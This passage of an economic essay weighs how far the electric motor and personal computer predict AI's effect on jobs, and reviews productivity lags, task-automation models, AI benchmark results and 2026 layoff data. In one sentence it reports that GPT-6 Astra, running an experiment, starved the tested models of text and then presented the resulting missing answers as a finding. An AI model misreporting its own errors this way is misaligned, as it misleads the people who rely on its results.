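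Mei extended the work in October 2026 to people who had lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI since 2025. Lichtenberg reports that they too took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and that they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei considers this comparable to the effects of earlier waves of technology. However, exposure means only that AI could do much of their work, and some of them will have lost their jobs for other reasons.

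In the historical data, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other workers displaced by technology. Workers who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, which Mei attributes to skills that were easier to use elsewhere. In the recent group, people aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers, and younger people took about three weeks longer.

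## Whether the electric motor and the personal computer are good guides to AI

Briggs and Kodnani also used history to estimate when AI would raise labor productivity and by how much. In their 2023 report with Hatzius and colleagues, they compare AI with two earlier general-purpose technologies (ones that most of the economy uses), the electric motor, which they date to about 1890, and the personal computer, which they date to 1981. In both cases, they write, a boom in labor productivity began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Productivity then grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years.

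None of this shows that displaced workers found new jobs, because output per hour can rise whether or not they do. The computer is also an awkward precedent for re-employment, since its boom came in decades when workers were displaced faster than new work was created. The comparison matters for jobs only indirectly. If productivity gains arrive slowly, workers have more time to adjust, and if the gains are large, people have more income to spend on things that others make.

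### Why the motor took decades to pay off

In his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economist Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had spread through American offices with little visible effect on productivity. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.) According to Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, David pointed out that electricity had been just as slow. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the lightbulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

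In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or waterwheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. By 1930, manufacturers had replaced this system with motors on individual machines, as Devine describes in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The change saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater output from the same labor and equipment mattered more.

Most of that gain required a different kind of building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that many factories at first used a motor to turn a section of the old shafting, which left the machines where they were. Once each machine had its own motor, a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts or walls strong enough to hold them. Owners could build single-story factories, arrange machines in the order the work was done, and alter one department without stopping the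 rest.

But scrapping a factory that still worked rarely paid. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and good investment conditions in the 1920s then encouraged companies to build new plants.

AI runs on computers that offices already have, so it could spread faster than the electric motor or the personal computer did. Briggs and Kodnani expected this in 2023 because people can use AI by writing ordinary sentences, and noted that ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days. They also thought US investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that annual spending on AI hardware alone rose by 2.1% of GDP between 2022 and late 2026.

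Companies may still have to reorganize before they get much out of AI. In the June 2026 podcast for Goldman Sachs, Neil Thompson gave the example of checking in patients at a doctor's office. AI can handle the conversation, but once a patient asks for medical advice, the AI needs access to private records, and someone has to build a system that provides that access safely. Acemoglu said most large employers still lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications, except in software engineering.

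### Does the 20-year lag hold?

The 20-year lag fits neither case well. Counting from 1890, it would put the surge in factory productivity in 1910, but David and Wright place it after the First World War. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. That makes the lag nearly 30 years. The halfway rule fits better, since electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power in 1919.

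For the computer, economists usually date the acceleration to about 1995, 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. The two lags average about 20 years, but the electric motor's is twice as long as the computer's. Briggs and Kodnani's chart obscures this difference because it plots growth over ten-year periods, which blurs the start of a boom. The lag also depends on what counts as the breakthrough, since Apple was already selling a personal computer in 1977.

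If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a lag of 14 years puts the AI boom in 2036, and a lag of 29 years puts it in 2051. The halfway rule could give an earlier date. Lichtenberg reports that, according to a Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of US business establishments now use AI and "another 28.2%" expect to within six months. The 28.2% is probably the expected total, because the forecast six months earlier was 22.7%, close to the 25.0% that followed. If it were instead an addition to the 25.0%, AI would pass the halfway mark by mid-2027.

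The adoption figures also measure different things. David and Wright's 50% is the share of factory *power* that came from electricity, so it reflects how heavily factories relied on electricity. The Census Bureau counts an establishment if it uses AI in any business function, however little. A company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Half of establishments could therefore be using AI long before it does close to half of the work it could do.

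It is also uncertain how much of the boom came from the electric motor, because labor became scarce at about the same time. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States. The war and then new laws stopped this, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labor led employers to choose workers more carefully and try harder to keep them, and that this combined with electrification to produce the boom. The scarcity of labor probably also made it easier for displaced workers to find jobs, so the 1920s were an easy test of whether such workers can be re-employed.

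Briggs and Kodnani also chose two technologies that were followed by booms. David and Wright mention lists of general-purpose technologies that include railways, lasers and the internet, and complain that such lists have grown too long. To know how often booms follow, we would also need to check technologies that disappointed. Two successes can show that a large payoff may come decades late, but they can't support a rule about when AI's payoff will arrive. Briggs and Kodnani estimate that the annual boost would be only about half as large if the gains took 20 years instead of ten.

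### If machines can also learn the new tasks

The electric motor and the personal computer left plenty of work that only people could do. Motors could turn lathes and computers could add up payrolls, but people still had to design the lathes and settle payroll disputes. So when these technologies made the country richer, much of the new demand was for human work. AI might be different, because it could learn many of the new tasks as well as the old ones.

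In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief, as quoted by Edwards, said that the role of humans in production "is bound to diminish", just as the role of horses had diminished and then disappeared. Tractors and trucks made farming and transport more productive, and the economy created a great deal of new work, but almost none of it went to horses because engines could do that work too. According to AEI, the United States now has six to seven million horses, about a third as many as in 1900.

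Daniel Susskind developed the argument in *A World Without Work* (2020). Economists have long warned against the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that the amount of work is fixed. Susskind agrees that technology increases the amount of work but argues that people won't necessarily do the additional work. As machines take on more kinds of task, they become more likely to be the better choice for that work too.

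Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh set out the conditions more exactly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can. They model work as tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines master ever more complex ones. If task complexity has no limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to what people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than companies build the equipment that would make them productive elsewhere.

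This is a serious problem for the argument from history, because we would expect eighty years of new work in either of Korinek and Suh's cases, as long as machines were still far from the limit. So even if the 60% figure is exactly right, we can't use it to determine which case we are in.

Even if the Goldman economists' condition holds and human labor keeps "a competitive advantage" in some parts of production, people could be badly paid for that work. If AI can draft a contract for $5 as well as a lawyer can, clients won't pay the lawyer much more than $5. Similarly, horses could still pull carts in 1950, but the work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

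AEI notes that Goldman's forecast is about AI that automates specific tasks inside companies, not AI that can replace people in general. The bank's January 2026 scenarios reflect this, since they vary how many people lose their jobs and how quickly, but in all of them there is human work for those people to go to. If AI spreads faster or displaces more workers than past technologies did, unemployment rises by about 1.2 percentage points at its peak, double the central forecast. In the worst combination the peak rise is 2.4 points, or roughly four million people, but it is still temporary.

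Thompson responds to the fear of mass job loss mostly by arguing that companies will be slow to adopt AI. A company will use AI for a task only once it can do the task, has the right information and costs less than a person, and Thompson expects the last two conditions to be met well after the first. In the 1980s, people identified many routine tasks that computers could do, but companies automated only a fraction of them. AI also makes mistakes, so someone has to check its output, which nobody does with a spreadsheet's arithmetic. This makes AI easier to use as a worker's tool than as a replacement.

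Thompson also expects AI to automate parts of most jobs rather than whole jobs, with varying results. Spell-checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading. The remaining proofreaders did harder work, such as improving the structure of an argument, and earned more, but there were fewer of them. Thompson grants that AI works more like a human mind than earlier machines did, and sees this as a reason to worry a little more. Thompson also says that "we really don't know" how job losses and new jobs will balance.

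Physical work is a better reason to expect new jobs, at least for now. Acemoglu estimates that physical tasks make up about half of work in the US economy, and AI can't do most of them without much better robots. Many of the jobs on Briggs's lists, such as electricians, nail technicians and pet groomers, involve manual work. So even if AI could do every new office task, rising incomes could still create work for people, though much of it would be in low-paid personal services.

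Briggs replies that people who predict permanent losses count the jobs that disappear but ignore new ones. Their record is poor. AEI observes that fears of human labor becoming obsolete are nearly as old as industrial machinery, and American employment has grown by more than half since Leontief's warning. But the record of failed predictions has the same weakness as the 60% figure. The number of American horses kept rising until about 1920, more than a century after the steam engine came into use, so someone in 1900 could have cited that long record as proof that machines were good for horses.

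### What AI could do by late 2026

In their 2023 baseline, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could do tasks up to difficulty 4 out of 7, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Their examples of difficulty 6 include studying international tax laws and explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience. The leading models of 2026 can do some of these harder tasks.

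Raising the limit to 6 barely changes the share of work exposed to AI, but it nearly doubles the estimated boost to productivity, from 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year. Briggs and Kodnani don't explain why. The most likely reason is that a small increase in exposure pushes many office jobs over the 50% threshold for replacement. If so, under the report's method, more capable AI would displace considerably more workers.

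AI models' performance on real work has been more uneven than a single scale of difficulty suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works, and graded them by the standard the group expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center, but in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

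An earlier round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two scored 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models.

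Hong and colleagues found that AI did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic although it had many examples of Epoch's plain style to follow. Designing a clean chart isn't especially difficult for a professional, so the kind of difficulty that Briggs and Kodnani's limit describes doesn't explain this failure. Most of the clerical work they consider exposed is well defined, so a test on research tasks may understate how close AI is to doing it.

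Hong and colleagues also dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Tests like this can therefore understate progress, because they leave out tasks that AI has mastered. AI is also improving quickly on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI system at first produced work as good as a professional's in 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so in 15.8%.

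These results support Thompson's view for now, because work that is 82% right still needs a person to finish it. They don't show that people will keep an advantage. The new tasks most likely to stay with people are those that are hard to define in advance.

### Job gains and losses so far

In December 2026 Briggs and Sarah Dong published figures that seem to show AI creating more jobs than it destroys. Lichtenberg reports that they found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI since May 2023. They also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centers rose by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole.

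Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. The 208,000 includes only announced layoffs for which a company named AI as a reason, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include people whose work AI didn't take over, since Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, suggests that some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI. The 319,000 is an estimate of how far employment exceeds a trend, not a count of people hired, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Few laid-off graphic designers will have become electricians, so the figure doesn't show that displaced workers are finding jobs.

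Announced layoffs are also erratic. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. Goldman's estimate of the overall effect is steadier, at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Displacing 15 million people over ten years would mean 125,000 a month, more than ten times as many. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 11,000 is a net loss and the 15 million includes people who quickly find other work. Still, displacement would probably have to speed up a lot to reach Briggs's 9%.

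AI is also spreading unevenly, much as Thompson expected. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. More than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to use it within six months, while adoption growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, even after the economists allowed for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping the worker, and they remained when technology companies were left out.

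In August 2026 the same economists put the gap for young workers at 19% in a paper titled *No Widespread Displacement*. The two findings are compatible because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, a change that would not show up in a count of layoffs.

Similarly, many new graduates with the most exposed degrees are finding work, but some of it pays less. The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that employment in this group fell by 5 percentage points at first, and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

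AI may not be the only cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a study cited by AEI, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparisons within firms make a general slump in technology a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out every other change that affected the same occupations.

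The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, has compared AI with earlier technologies by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations changes. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the results for the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix changed slightly faster than in the same stage of the computer and internet eras, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The results were similar by mid-2026. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports only a modest effect on employment, and no jump in how long people from occupations highly exposed to AI stay unemployed.

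So far, AI resembles the computer and the internet at the same age. But computers took decades to change the workplace, and the comparison covers less than four years. It also doesn't measure changes within an occupation, such as when a law firm keeps its lawyers but stops hiring new graduates, or when a designer's job becomes correcting what AI produces.
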